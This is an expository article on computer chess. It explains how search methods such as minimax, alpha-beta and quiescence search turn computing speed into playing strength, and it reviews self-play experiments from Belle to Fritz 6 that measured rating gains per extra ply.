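# Computer chess and Go: how playing strength depends on computing speed

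## How speed becomes playing strength, and how strength is measured

Computer chess and computer Go are branches of artificial intelligence in which researchers write programs, and sometimes build special machines, to play the two board games. Work on chess picked up in the late 1940s, when the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined the design that later chess programs followed. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo achieved a comparable result in Go, beating Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals.

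Computers became enormously faster over the same decades, which raises the question of how much of the rise in playing strength came from speed and how much from better programs. This is unusually easy to study in games because the rules are exact, every game ends in a result, and a program can play thousands of games against an opponent that differs from it in only one respect. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, dates the earliest attempts to study it to 1978, when Jim Gillogly and Monroe Newborn independently plotted the strength of chess programs against the power of their computers. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson introduced the self-play match, in which two copies of one program differ only in search depth, speed or thinking time.

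### Searching a tree of moves

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those replies. One move by one player is a ply, so a search of 8 plies covers four moves by each side. Each board state the program examines is a position, or node, and the positions form a tree that branches at every ply.

If a program could follow every line to the end of the game, it would need no judgement. Hsu (1999), the designer of Deep Blue's chess chips, explains the procedure with three values: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. When the program is to move, a position is worth the highest value among the positions that can follow. When the opponent is to move, it is worth the lowest, because the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Applying this rule, called minimax, backwards from the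 final positions gives the best first move.

Chess is far too large to search to the end of the game. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) gives an average of about 35 legal moves per position. That makes 1,225 positions after two plies, 1.5 million after four and more than two trillion after eight. Shannon therefore proposed stopping at a chosen depth and scoring the positions there with an evaluation function, a rule that assigns a number to a position without searching further.

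Most of that number is a count of pieces. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives the usual values: 3 to 3.5 pawns for a knight or bishop, about 5 for a rook, and between 8.5 and 10 for a queen. Programmers add smaller terms for king safety, piece mobility and the arrangement of the pawns. Adding more terms improves the estimate but takes more time per position, so the program examines fewer positions.

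A small example shows minimax at work. Suppose that the program has three moves, that the opponent has three replies to each, and that the search stops after those two plies. The evaluation function gives these values, in pawns, from the program's side:

| Program's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +5 | +4 | +3 |
| B | +2 | +6 | +9 | +2 |
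| C | +1 | +7 | +8 | +1 |

The program plays A. Moves B and C lead to some much better positions, but the opponent would not allow them.

### Alpha-beta search

The program did not need all nine values. After examining A, it knows that A guarantees +3. The first reply to B gives +2, so the opponent can hold B to +2 or less, and B cannot beat A whatever the other two replies are worth. The program can skip those two replies, and after the first reply to C it can skip the rest of C too. It reaches the same decision after examining five of the nine positions. This method is called alpha-beta search, after the two bounds that the program carries through the tree: alpha, the value that the side to move has already secured, and beta, the value above which the opponent would avoid the position.

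The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program examines C first, then B, then A, each move turns out better than the one before, so the program can't skip any of the nine positions.

To reject a bad move, a program needs only one good reply to it. To be sure that the reply is good, however, it must check every answer. The tree therefore alternates between plies where one move is enough and plies where all of them count, so only about half the plies multiply the work by the full number of moves. Marsland credits the exact result to Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore (1975). With m legal moves in every position, a depth of d plies and the best move always first, alpha-beta examines

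m^⌈d/2⌉ + m^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

positions at the final ply, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ rounding down. For the small tree above that is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For chess, with m = 35, it gives:

| Depth in plies | Every line | Alpha-beta, best case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3,001,249 |

At best, an eight-ply alpha-beta search takes about twice as much computation as a four-ply search of every line. Hsu therefore says that alpha-beta roughly doubles search depth.

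Real programs can come close to the best case even though they cannot know the best move in advance. One method is to search to one ply, then two, then three, each time starting with the moves that looked best in the previous round. Marsland found that these preliminary rounds added only about 5% to the time of a direct search, even without stored results to guide them. Another method is the transposition table, which stores positions already examined and helps because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. When Marsland combined several such methods, searches to odd depths came close to the theoretical minimum.

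### Quiescence search

A search that stops at a fixed depth can misjudge the final position. If the last move of a line is a queen capturing a defended pawn, the evaluation function counts an extra pawn and misses the loss of the queen on the next ply. Programs therefore continue past the chosen depth with captures, and sometimes checks, until the position is quiet enough to score. This extension, called quiescence search, does not prevent every such error. Marsland describes a position in which Black will lose the queen but can delay the loss by blocking a bishop with pawns. An eight-ply search may give up four pawns and score the queen as saved, because the queen's capture now falls just beyond the last ply. Programmers call this the horizon effect.

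Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that searched four plies deeper. By his figures, quiescence search multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four, while four more plies multiply it by up to a thousand. Quiescence search therefore takes one or two doublings of speed to give a gain that would otherwise take up to about ten.

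### From plies to doublings

Some experiments measure how much strength a program gains from searching one ply deeper, and others how much it gains from a faster machine. Converting between the two requires the effective branching factor b, which is how many times more positions a program must search to look one ply deeper.

For alpha-beta in chess, b follows from the formula above. The best-case count grows unevenly, by a factor of 18 from four plies to five but only 1.9 from five to six. Over any two plies it grows about 35-fold, so the average factor per ply is √35, or about 5.9. Regan also gives about 6 for alpha-beta with good move ordering and no other search improvements. Hsu's factor of a thousand for four plies implies 5.6.

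Now suppose that a program needs a time proportional to b^d to search d plies. One more ply takes b times as long. A machine that is k doublings faster does 2^k times as much work in the same time, so it gains exactly one ply when 2^k = b, that is, when k = log2(b). If each doubling adds a certain number of Elo points (the rating scale explained below), then

Elo per ply = log2(b) × Elo per doubling.

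With b = 6, log2(b) is 2.58, so a program that gains 70 points per doubling gains about 181 per ply. Conversely, a gain of 200 points per ply, roughly what Thompson measured for his machine Belle, equals about 77 per doubling.

Later programs have a much smaller b. Regan credits two methods in particular. Late move reductions search the less promising moves to a smaller depth. The null move gives the opponent two moves in a row, and if the position is still good enough, the program drops the line early. With such methods b falls below 2. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* reports Ed Schröder's estimate of about 2 for his program ProDeo, so each extra ply takes about one doubling of speed. A gain of 100 points per ply therefore means 39 points per doubling in a program with b = 6 and 100 in a program with b = 2, so comparing the two programs by their gains per ply would be misleading.

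The conversion is only approximate, because it treats the gain per doubling as constant over the ply in question and because b varies with the position and the depth. Heinz points out that "depth" is also ambiguous. In theory, a fixed-depth search follows every line equally far, but the number usually refers to the program's main depth setting, and the program still extends some lines and cuts others short. A twelve-ply search by a selective program is therefore not equivalent to a twelve-ply full-width search.

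### The Elo scale

The Elo rating, which the US Chess Federation adopted first and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) around 1970, turns results into numbers. The difference D between two players' ratings predicts the scoring rate w of one against the other, where w is points won divided by games played and a draw counts as half a point. In its usual form

w = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), and therefore D = 400 × log10(w / (1 − w)).

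At a scoring rate of 75%, w/(1 − w) is 3, the logarithm of 3 is 0.477, and D is 191. FIDE's official conversion table differs slightly from the formula, because FIDE derived its table from the normal distribution, as the FIDE (2003) handbook states:

| Scoring rate | Gap by the formula | Gap in FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 72 |
| 75% | 191 | 193 |
| 90% | 382 | 366 |

The conversions differ little for close matches and more for lopsided ones, so an experimenter who reports points per ply from a 90% score has to say which conversion they used.

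Chance affects the estimated rating gap more than the choice of curve does. Heinz gives the standard error of a scoring rate w over n games as √(w(1 − w)/n). Several early experiments used matches of 20 games. A score of 75% over 20 games has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the rating gap runs from about 42 to 477 points. Over 1,000 games it narrows to between 167 and 217. Heinz counts a draw as half a win and half a loss, which overstates the error when many games are drawn, but the early matches were still much too short to show whether the seventh ply was worth less than the sixth. He estimated that detecting such a decline takes at least about 1,000 games per match.

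Draws also limit how high ratings can go. Regan argues that if a program can draw some share of its games against any opponent, no opponent can be rated more than a fixed number of points above it. If it always draws half its games and loses the rest, it scores 25%, and the limit is 191 points. As play approaches perfection, extra speed may keep improving the moves while barely changing the ratings.

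### Why ratings from different sources do not match

In a self-play match, the two copies search to different depths but have the same evaluation function and the same gaps in their chess knowledge. The deeper copy can exploit almost every mistake the shallower one makes by not searching far enough, but neither can exploit the gaps they share. A human opponent has different strengths and may exploit those gaps. Hsu gives the example of a 1984 match between the program Cray Blitz and David Levy, an International Master of comparable playing strength. Levy targeted the program's known weaknesses and won 4–0.

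Programmers mostly expect self-play to exaggerate improvements. Romstad, in *On engine testing again!*, a forum discussion among chess programmers, wrote that it "tends to exaggerate the difference in strength" between two versions, and welcomed this because small improvements become easier to detect. CRoberson, in *Issue with self play testing*, warned that self-play can also understate a gain, because a narrow set of opponents may never produce the positions in which a change helps. These are working programmers' impressions, and in 2000 Heinz still listed the size of self-play rating gaps among the "unresolved questions". It is plausible that self-play exaggerates gains, but nobody has a fixed factor for converting a self-play gain into a gain against people.

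The time limit also matters, because a rating from fast games is weak evidence of strength in slow ones. According to Hsu, a computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, in a game with five minutes for each player, and the first such win in a regulation game came 11 years later.

Even among humans, the curve is only approximate. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* counted 836 games between players exactly 400 points apart, in which the stronger player scored 88.2%. The formula predicts 90.9%, and FIDE's table gives 92%.

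There is also no single Elo scale. FIDE (2023) calls its scale "an arbitrary one", and adding 100 points to every player's rating would indeed change no prediction. Ratings depend on who plays whom and on each federation's adjustments. In 2024 FIDE raised ratings below 2000, so that a 1200 became a 1520, and US Chess (2024) revised its conversion formula in response. The new formula converts a FIDE rating of 2500 to a US Chess rating of 2570, and 1500 to 1778. It applies to current ratings, not to those from the 1980s. *The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) describes six separate systems within US Chess alone, for different speeds and for online and over-the-board play.

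Ratings on lists of chess programs come from games between programs, which, in Regan's words, "do not connect into the human rating system". He counts only a few hundred games between humans and computers under standard tournament conditions over forty years, and at most a dozen for each major version of a program. One engine list he consulted in 2017 had no program rated above 3230, while the highest human rating was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The best programs were clearly stronger than Carlsen, but the 348-point difference does not predict the score of a match.

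Researchers have also tried to measure strength without playing games. In 1982 Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec published a test of 24 positions, half of them tactical and half about strategy, especially the handling of pawns. They gave it to programs and to human players of known rating, and the scores rose with the ratings. Programs now solve the tactical positions at once, but some of the strategic ones still take a deep search. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength* cautions that finding the best move in test positions does not necessarily mean winning games. Matches remain the standard measure, and the gap between two ratings is most reliable when both come from the same pool of players under the same time limit.

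### Three tests for a binding constraint

The rating points gained per doubling of speed show that speed helps, but not that a lack of speed held the field back. Speed held it back only if computing power was the binding constraint, meaning the input whose increase would have raised performance at the time, while more of the other inputs would not have. The inputs here are computing power and ideas, where "ideas" covers search methods, evaluation functions and knowledge of chess or Go. Three tests help show which one was binding.

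The faster-machine test runs the same program on a faster machine or with more thinking time. A large gain in playing strength shows that the extra computing power helped, while a small gain suggests that the program's knowledge or method was the limit. The test alone is weak evidence that computing power was the limit, since better ideas might have produced the same gain on the old machine.

The newer-program test runs a newer program on the same machine, so it measures that alternative directly. Regan reports a more severe version, published by A. Silver in 2014, in which a then-current chess program on a smartphone soundly beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware fifty times faster. A fiftyfold difference in speed is 5.6 doublings, so if each doubling was worth 70 points, the older program's hardware gave it an advantage of about 395 points.

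The earlier-date test checks whether the program that reached a milestone could have played well enough on machines from years earlier. If so, there was a hardware overhang, meaning that enough computing power was available before the program existed. If not, computing power was the limit at the earlier date, at least for that method. The test is most informative where a new method arrived suddenly, as Monte Carlo tree search (which evaluates positions using quick random games) did in Go.

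Improvements in a program can themselves depend on computing power, which complicates both tests that credit the program. Regan notes that programmers now set the weights in their evaluation functions by massive empirical testing. A modern program may run well on an old computer and still contain the results of more testing than any old computer could have done. It would pass the earlier-date test although nobody could have produced it at that date.

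A better search method increases the depth gained from each later doubling of speed. One doubling adds about 0.2 plies to a search of every line, about 0.4 with b = 6 and a whole ply with b = 2. Faster computers can also change the choice of search method. Cray Blitz began as a selective program, which discarded some moves in every position and sometimes discarded a good one. Marsland recounts that a faster computer let its programmers stop discarding moves this way and still keep much of the program's time-consuming chess knowledge.

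## Belle: the first self-play experiments, 1978 to 1983

### Gillogly's technology curve and Newborn's rule

James Gillogly wrote a chess program called Technology, or Tech, at Carnegie Mellon University in 1970. Most chess programmers then wanted their programs to pick out a few promising moves in each position. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Tech* quotes Gillogly on why he tried a plain search of every move instead. At the first annual computer championship, in New York in 1970, a program on a small Varian minicomputer did surprisingly well, mostly through lucky pairings, and people began to wonder whether a plain search could play respectable chess.

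*The Technology Chess Program* (Gillogly, 1988), a reprint of his paper from the early 1970s, describes Tech, a program that searched every legal move. Its evaluation function counted only the pieces. When several moves came out equal in material, Tech chose between them with a limited positional analysis, which it applied only to the moves it could play immediately, not deeper in the tree. Gillogly proposed Tech as a benchmark because a program with so little chess knowledge would improve mainly when computers did. Tech finished second in the 1971 and 1972 championships of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main annual event for chess programs in North America.

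Gillogly introduced the "technology curve" in his 1978 doctoral thesis. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it plots playing strength against the binary logarithm of positions searched per second. Each unit on the horizontal axis is one doubling of speed, so the slope is the Elo gain per doubling.

The curve can also express the value of chess knowledge as computing speed. If the plain program gains 100 points per doubling of speed, and another program running at the same speed plays 200 points better, the second program's extra knowledge is equivalent to two doublings, or a computer four times as fast. Szabo (1984), in *Computer chess tactics and strategy*, used the curve this way and ranked Nuchess as the best program of its day. Szabo's own program, Tech3, had a simple evaluation function based on material, yet it solved 274 of 300 problems from a 1958 book of chess exercises. Szabo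 judged that this compared well with Belle's result after allowing for the difference in machine power. A deep enough search can evidently solve many tactical problems with very little chess knowledge.

Monroe Newborn compared the number of positions that existing tournament programs searched in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move, with the playing strength implied by their results. From this he derived the rule that doubling the speed of a full-width program adds 100 rating points. The programs he used searched about four to six plies.

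A game between two different programs is a weak test of the effect of speed because the programs differ in other ways too. In 1978 Belle searched about 5,000 positions per second, and its main rival, Northwestern University's Chess 4.7, about 3,500. Belle won their game and the ACM championship. By Newborn's rule the difference in speed was worth about 51 points, but the result of the game cannot separate this effect from those of the programs' different evaluation functions, search methods and authors.

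A plot of strength against speed across different programs can overstate or understate the value of speed. Programs on newer and faster computers have usually had more years of work put into them, so some of the gains that appear to come from speed may come from better programming. But a program with an elaborate evaluation function examines fewer positions per second, so it appears on the plot as a slow program that plays well, which makes speed look less valuable than it is. David Levy and Newborn later plotted the best tournament performances against the years in which programs achieved them, which combines the effects of faster computers and better programming. Heinz says that all these comparisons led to speculative extrapolation, and quotes Levy's own name for the activity, the "meta-science of prediction in computer chess".

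### How Belle worked

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, and Joe Condon, a physicist, built Belle at Bell Laboratories. Thompson wrote the programs and Condon designed the circuits. Belle began in the early 1970s as software on a minicomputer, and over the following years they moved one part of the program after another into special-purpose hardware.

The Chessprogramming wiki describes the final design in detail. The move generator had one circuit for each of the 64 squares. Each circuit sent signals to its neighbours to represent the attacks of the piece on its square, and an empty square passed along the signals of rooks, bishops and queens. The generator had two instructions:

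- "Find victim" made all 64 circuits work at once and gave the square of the most valuable piece that the side to move could capture.
- "Find aggressor" gave the square of the least valuable piece that could capture it.

Belle therefore generated a pawn taking a queen before a queen taking a pawn. This order suits alpha-beta search, because a strong capture often refutes the opponent's previous move. Belle recorded the squares it had already tried at each ply, so repeating the two instructions generated all the moves, with moves to empty squares last.

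The evaluation hardware had a fast part and a slow part. The fast part kept a running total of the values and placement of the pieces and updated it after each move. Often this total alone was enough to show that the opponent would avoid the position, and Belle could drop the line. Otherwise the slow part took eight cycles to assess pawn structure, mobility and the squares around the kings, again with one circuit per square. The transposition table was a separate one-megabyte memory that held about 131,000 positions. A small processor with a built-in program ran the alpha-beta search and coordinated the rest.

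These circuits raised Belle's speed from 200 positions per second in software to about 160,000 in 1980, or 9.6 doublings. The formula for the best case of alpha-beta, with 35 legal moves in every position, shows roughly what that meant for search depth at three minutes per move:

| Version of Belle | Positions per second | Positions in three minutes | Deepest full search that fits | Positions needed for one more ply |
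|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, early 1970s | 200 | 36,000 | 4 plies | 44,099 |
| Second version, 1978 | 5,000 | 900,000 | 6 plies | 1.5 million |
| Final version, 1980 | 160,000 | 28.8 million | 8 plies | 54 million |

These depths agree fairly well with the reported ones. Marsh's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master* gives four plies for the early program and eight for the machine that won the 1978 championship. Thompson also remembered eight plies for Belle. But eight plies fits the 1980 machine better than the 1978 one, which could search fewer than a third of the positions that an eight-ply search needs even in the best case.

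*Brute Force vs Knowledge*, from the Computer History Museum, puts Belle's cost at $17,000, and *a short history of computer chess* says it had many hundreds of chips worth about $20,000. Most of the chips were standard parts that anyone with the design could have bought. In 1982 Belle beat Cray Blitz, which ran on a $10 million supercomputer. Belle's speed came less from expensive computing than from circuits that did nothing but play chess. Computing power and ideas are hard to separate here, because Condon's design was an idea whose whole effect was to let Belle examine more positions per second.

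Better search methods could also make Belle faster without any change to the hardware. John Fishburn, who joined Bell Laboratories in 1981, recalled that Thompson had read a 1980 paper on searching with null windows and used it to make Belle 1.5 times as fast. A null window sets alpha and beta so close together that the search can only determine whether a move is better than the best one so far, which takes less computation than finding the move's exact value. The speedup was a little over half a doubling, worth about 58 points by Newborn's rule.

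Belle won the ACM championship in 1978, 1980, 1981, 1982 and 1986, and the World Computer Chess Championship in Linz, Austria, in 1980. In 1983 it scored 8.5 points from 12 games at the US Open, and the US Chess Federation awarded it the title of master, with a rating of 2250. Most accounts call it the first computer to become a master, but *Chess and Informatics* says that Cray Blitz achieved the first master rating in 1981 and that Belle followed soon after. These accounts may not conflict, since a program can reach a master's rating before a federation grants it the title.

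### The 1982 experiment

In Thompson's self-play matches, only the search depth differed between the two sides, which removed the main fault of the earlier comparisons. He fixed the depth and let each search finish, so the results do not depend on how fast the machine was. This matters because the date of the experiments is unclear. Thompson published the first in 1982 and the second, with Condon, in 1983, but Newborn later placed both in the late 1970s, when the machine was much slower.

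Even at a fixed depth, Belle searched lines with many checks further than other lines, because it did not count moves out of check as plies.

In the first experiment, versions of Belle that differed by one ply played matches of 20 games. The depths ran from 3 to 8 plies, which makes five matches and 100 games. The three-ply version took 4 points of 20 from the four-ply version, and the four-ply version took 5.5 of 20 from the five-ply version:

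| Match | Score of the deeper version | Scoring rate | Rating gap by the Elo formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 plies against 3 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 241 |
| 5 plies against 4 | 14.5 of 20 | 72.5% | 168 |

Heinz gives the average gain over all five matches as 246 points per ply. If that is the plain average of the five gaps, the gaps in the three matches between deeper versions averaged about 274 points, which corresponds to a score of about 16.5 out of 20. The gain from an extra ply was at least as large at six, seven and eight plies as at four and five. Thompson found no diminishing returns, but 20-game matches are too short to rule them out.

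People were surprised that the benefit of each extra ply did not shrink as programs searched deeper. Heinz notes that almost everybody expected it to, since a program that already searches deeply makes fewer mistakes for another ply to correct.

### The 1983 experiment

Condon and Thompson then ran a larger tournament among six versions of Belle, which searched 4 to 9 plies. Each version played 20 games against every other, 300 games in all, so the experimenters could rate all six from the combined results.

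Most of the useful evidence came from nine of the 15 matches, or 180 games. The other six matches were between versions at least three plies apart. Heinz gives an average of 217 points per ply for this experiment, so versions three plies apart differ by 651 points, and the weaker one should score about half a point in 20 games. In the nine-ply version's match against the four-ply version, the weaker one should score 0.04 points. A 20–0 result shows that one side is far stronger, but not by how much.

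The average gain fell from 246 points per ply in 1982 to 217 in 1983. Chance alone could easily produce a 29-point difference in experiments of this size. The experiments also covered different depths, because the 1983 one left out the step from three plies to four and added the step from eight to nine.

Condon and Thompson compared the 1983 results with a prediction of 250 points per ply. They found that the prediction held from four plies to six, but that ratings grew more slowly beyond that. The average gain of 217 points per ply makes a total of 1,085 points from the four-ply version to the nine-ply version. If the first two added plies gave 250 points each, the last three gave an average of 195, or less if the first two gave more.

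Heinz also sees a slight hint of diminishing returns from six plies onwards, but stresses that it is not statistically significant. Newborn later placed the diminishing returns at ratings above about 2000. The two descriptions are close, because if the eight-ply version is given Belle's tournament rating of 2250, an average gain of 217 puts the seven-ply version at 2033.

Condon and Thompson explicitly left any major conclusions to their readers. Szabo and Szabo (1988) combined both Belle experiments with several thousand games of their own between copies of one program on two home computers, and concluded that the advantage of better technology "rapidly decreases" as machines and algorithms become more powerful. The Belle results alone support only a weaker conclusion. Even if the gain from each extra ply did decline, a gain of 195 points still means that the version searching one ply deeper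 would score about 75%.

In 1985 Newborn used Belle to study searches deeper than nine plies without playing any games. He had it search 447 positions from real games to 11 plies and counted how often the deeper search changed its choice of move at each depth. He assumed that the new move was usually better, so searching to a depth where the choice often changes should add strength. According to Heinz, Newborn's figures correlated closely with Thompson's self-play results. The method avoids the huge number of games played in long matches, but it does not distinguish a change that wins a game from a change between two moves of nearly equal value.

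### Newborn's rule against Belle's results

Condon and Thompson took Belle's effective branching factor to be 5.5, so searching one more ply takes log2(5.5) = 2.46 doublings of speed. At Newborn's 100 points per doubling, the predicted gain is 246 points per ply, which Condon and Thompson rounded to 250. The 1982 experiment also gave 246.

The agreement is partly luck, because the answer depends on the branching factor. *a short history of computer chess* says that a program needs a fivefold increase in speed to go one ply deeper, and Regan's figure for plain alpha-beta with good move ordering is about 6. The table converts the average gains from both experiments into points per doubling at each of the three values:

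| Experiment | Points per ply | Branching factor 5 | Branching factor 5.5 | Branching factor 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982, depths 3 to 8 | 246 | 106 | 100 | 95 |
| 1983, depths 4 to 9 | 217 | 93 | 88 | 84 |

Depending on the assumption used, Belle gained between 84 and 106 points per doubling of speed. If each extra ply takes 5.5 times as much computation, the 1983 estimate of 195 points for each of the last three plies equals 79 points per doubling. Newborn's rule therefore describes Belle fairly well up to about six plies but somewhat overestimates its gains beyond that.

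The close agreement between the two methods is a little odd, because programmers mostly expect self-play to exaggerate differences in strength. Belle's gain per doubling should therefore have been higher than Newborn's figure, which came from tournaments against varied opponents. One possible explanation is that Newborn's figure was also too high, because his faster programs were better programmed too. That would also fit Newborn's observation that ratings on his chart of tournament programs rose almost in a straight line to about 2500, whereas Belle's curve bent at about 2000. Better programming in the stronger programs could have hidden a bend that would have appeared if only their speed had changed. The data from these years cannot confirm this, since nobody had run the same set of programs at several speeds against a common set of opponents.

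The experiments allow an estimate of how much Condon's circuits strengthened Belle. The circuits let it search eight plies instead of four, and at 217 to 246 points per ply, the four extra plies added about 870 to 985 points in self-play. The gain against people was probably smaller, but it seems unlikely that Belle could have become a master at the speed of the original software.

### Thompson's forecast of 12 or 13 plies

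In the early 1980s Thompson also estimated that a program would have to search 12 or 13 plies deep to play at the level of the world champion. He explained in the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005) that he meant a program that could compete for the world title, though it might not win it. He called his method "really fake-y back of the envelope calculations".

Thompson remembered a gain of 100 rating points for each doubling of speed in that period. He thought the curve was bound to level off eventually, but that Belle was still on the steep part, so nobody could tell from the data where it would bend. He thought Belle's rating was probably 2300. He said he had never worked for rating points, although a programmer could gain more of them by studying particular opponents, preparing openings and setting traps.

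Thompson gave no worked calculation for his figure of 12 or 13 plies, but the published ratings allow a rough check. At the average gain of 217 points per ply, a machine rated 2250 at Belle's depth of eight plies would need about three more plies to reach 2882, the highest human rating mentioned earlier. Thompson's figure is four or five plies beyond Belle's eight, so he must have allowed for a gain of no more than about 126 to 158 points per ply. The gain would be even smaller if he was aiming for the champions of the early 1980s, who were rated below 2882. The check mixes ratings from different federations and periods, but it suggests that Thompson expected the gain per ply to fall well below what he had measured.

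With a branching factor of 5.5, searching four more plies requires a machine about 915 times as fast as Belle, and searching five more requires one about 5,000 times as fast. Belle searched 160,000 positions per second, so the machine would need to search roughly 150 million to 800 million. The forecast also assumed that speed would be enough, with no great improvement in the program's chess knowledge. Deep Blue's full-width search reached about 12 plies when it beat Kasparov in 1997, but its evaluation function differed from Belle's, so it is not a clean test of the forecast.

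## The search for diminishing returns, from Hitech to Houdini

Belle gained 217 to 246 points for each extra ply, but its matches were too short to show whether the gain shrank as the search went deeper. From 1988 onwards, other programmers repeated the experiment with their own programs. Whether the gain shrank mattered for forecasts like Thompson's. If every doubling of speed adds the same number of points, anyone who knows how fast computers improve can predict when a program will reach a given rating, but if each doubling adds less than the one before, the program will reach that rating later.

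### Five more experiments, 1988 to 1997

In 1988 the Szabos ran a program called TechMate on two Atari ST home computers. They varied only its thinking time and found that each doubling gained 156 points on average. Heinz, who reviewed all these experiments in 2000, notes that their matches ranged from 32 games to 1,367. The gain per doubling declined slightly at long thinking times, but the Szabos played too few games at those times to draw reliable conclusions.

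In 1990 Hans Berliner's group at Carnegie Mellon University compared its chess machine Hitech with Lotech, a variant with much of the chess knowledge removed. Each program played at six search depths, from 4 to 9 plies, and each of the twelve versions played 16 games against every other. Lotech gained 232 rating points per ply and Hitech 195. A program with less knowledge may gain more from deeper search because the search makes up for some of the missing knowledge, but with matches this short the difference could also be chance.

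In 1994, Peter Mysliwietz tested his program Zugzwang on a parallel computer by varying the number of processors. He played versions against each other that differed in speed by a factor of about two. The gain averaged 109 points per doubling over nine doublings, and he saw no decline. Jonathan Schaeffer tested Phoenix in 1996, and Andreas Junghanns, Yngvi Björnsson and others tested The Turk in 1997. Both programs came from the University of Alberta.

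| Program | Year | What varied | Games in all | Games per match | Average gain | Sign of a decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechMate | 1988 | Thinking time | 6,882 | 32 to 1,367 | 156 per doubling | Slight, at long times |
| Hitech | 1990 | 4 to 9 plies | 1,056 with Lotech | 16 | 195 per ply | Possible from 6 plies |
| Lotech | 1990 | 4 to 9 plies | 1,056 with Hitech | 16 | 232 per ply | Possible from 6 plies |
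| Zugzwang | 1994 | Processors, 9 doublings | 450 | 50 | 109 per doubling | None |
| Phoenix | 1996 | 3 to 9 plies | 120 | 20 | 228 per ply | Only in the last match |
| The Turk | 1997 | 3 to 9 plies | 480 | 80 | About 200 per ply | None; scores rose from 6 plies |

With a branching factor of 6, a gain of 195 to 232 points per ply equals 75 to 90 points per doubling, which is close to Belle's figures. TechMate's gain of 156 points per doubling is much higher, possibly because it ran on slow home computers and searched to shallower depths, where another ply uncovers more mistakes.

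### Why short matches could not settle the question

A 75% score was typical in these experiments, and over 20 games it leaves the true rating gap anywhere between 42 and 477 points. The standard-error formula gives these intervals for the match length of each experiment:

| Games per match | Experiment | True scoring rate, 95% interval | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Hitech and Lotech | 54% to 96% | 26 to 562 |
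| 20 | Belle, Phoenix | 56% to 94% | 42 to 477 |
| 50 | Zugzwang | 63% to 87% | 92 to 330 |
| 80 | The Turk | 66% to 84% | 111 to 294 |
| 1,000 | Heinz's minimum | 72% to 78% | 167 to 217 |

The 16-game row is too generous, because Heinz trusts the formula only when each side has scored more than four points.

Showing a decline is harder still, since it means comparing two uncertain scores. Heinz counts two matches as different only when their intervals do not overlap. Suppose the deeper version scores 75% at one depth. With 20 games per match, its score at a greater depth would have to fall to about 35% before the intervals separated, so the deeper version would have to lose the match. With 80 games, it would have to fall to about 55%. With 1,000 games, Heinz's minimum, a fall to 69.5% is enough, which corresponds to a drop from 191 points per ply to about 143, or roughly a quarter of the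 gain.

He also pointed out that nobody else could repeat the earlier experiments. The programs were private, and Belle, Hitech, Lotech and Zugzwang needed special hardware.

### The Fritz 6 experiment

For his own experiment Heinz chose Fritz 6, a commercial program by Frans Morsch and Matthias Feist that ran on ordinary PCs. At his request, its publisher, ChessBase, added an option to make two copies search to different depths. Heinz gave both copies the same amount of memory for stored positions and switched off the endgame databases, the learning functions and thinking on the opponent's time. The program chose openings at random from a large book, and the two copies played each opening twice, swapping colours. To check that the book was fair, he also played an eight-ply version against itself, and White scored 51.4% over 2,500 games.

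The first report, in May 2000, covered 14,650 games between versions one ply apart, which several PCs had played over a period of months. Heinz then brought all seven matches to 3,000 games each, 21,000 in all. Haworth (2002), in *Self-play*, published the final counts. The last column below, the deeper version's share of the games that did not end in a draw, comes from those counts:

| Match | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Gain in points | Share of decisive games won |
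|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 plies against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 71.5% | 159 | 81% |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 72.5% | 169 | 85% |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 68.8% | 137 | 81% |
| 9 against 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 68.4% | 134 | 81% |
| 10 against 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 65.9% | 115 | 81% |
| 11 against 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 62.9% | 92 | 76% |
| 12 against 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 61.8% | 84 | 75% |

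In the first self-play experiment in chess to show diminishing returns with statistical confidence, the gain in playing strength from each extra ply of search halved between seven plies and twelve.

Heinz's two results for the nine-ply version are hard to reconcile. In the first report it scored 66.4% over 2,500 games, a gain of 118 points, and in the final counts it scored 68.4% over 3,000, a gain of 134. If Heinz only added 500 games, the nine-ply version must have scored 78% in them, which chance can hardly explain. He may have replayed the match, or one of the counts may be wrong. The conclusion holds with either figure, since a gain of 118 would only make the decline smoother.

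Haworth found that Heinz's statistics were too cautious. To get the standard error of the difference between two match scores, Heinz in effect added the standard errors of the two matches. When the matches are independent, their variances add instead, which gives a smaller standard error. Heinz also overstated the errors by using s(1 − s) as the variance per game, where s is the scoring rate. If d is the share of draws, the correct variance is s(1 − s) − d/4. For the last match, this correction cuts the standard error by about a third.

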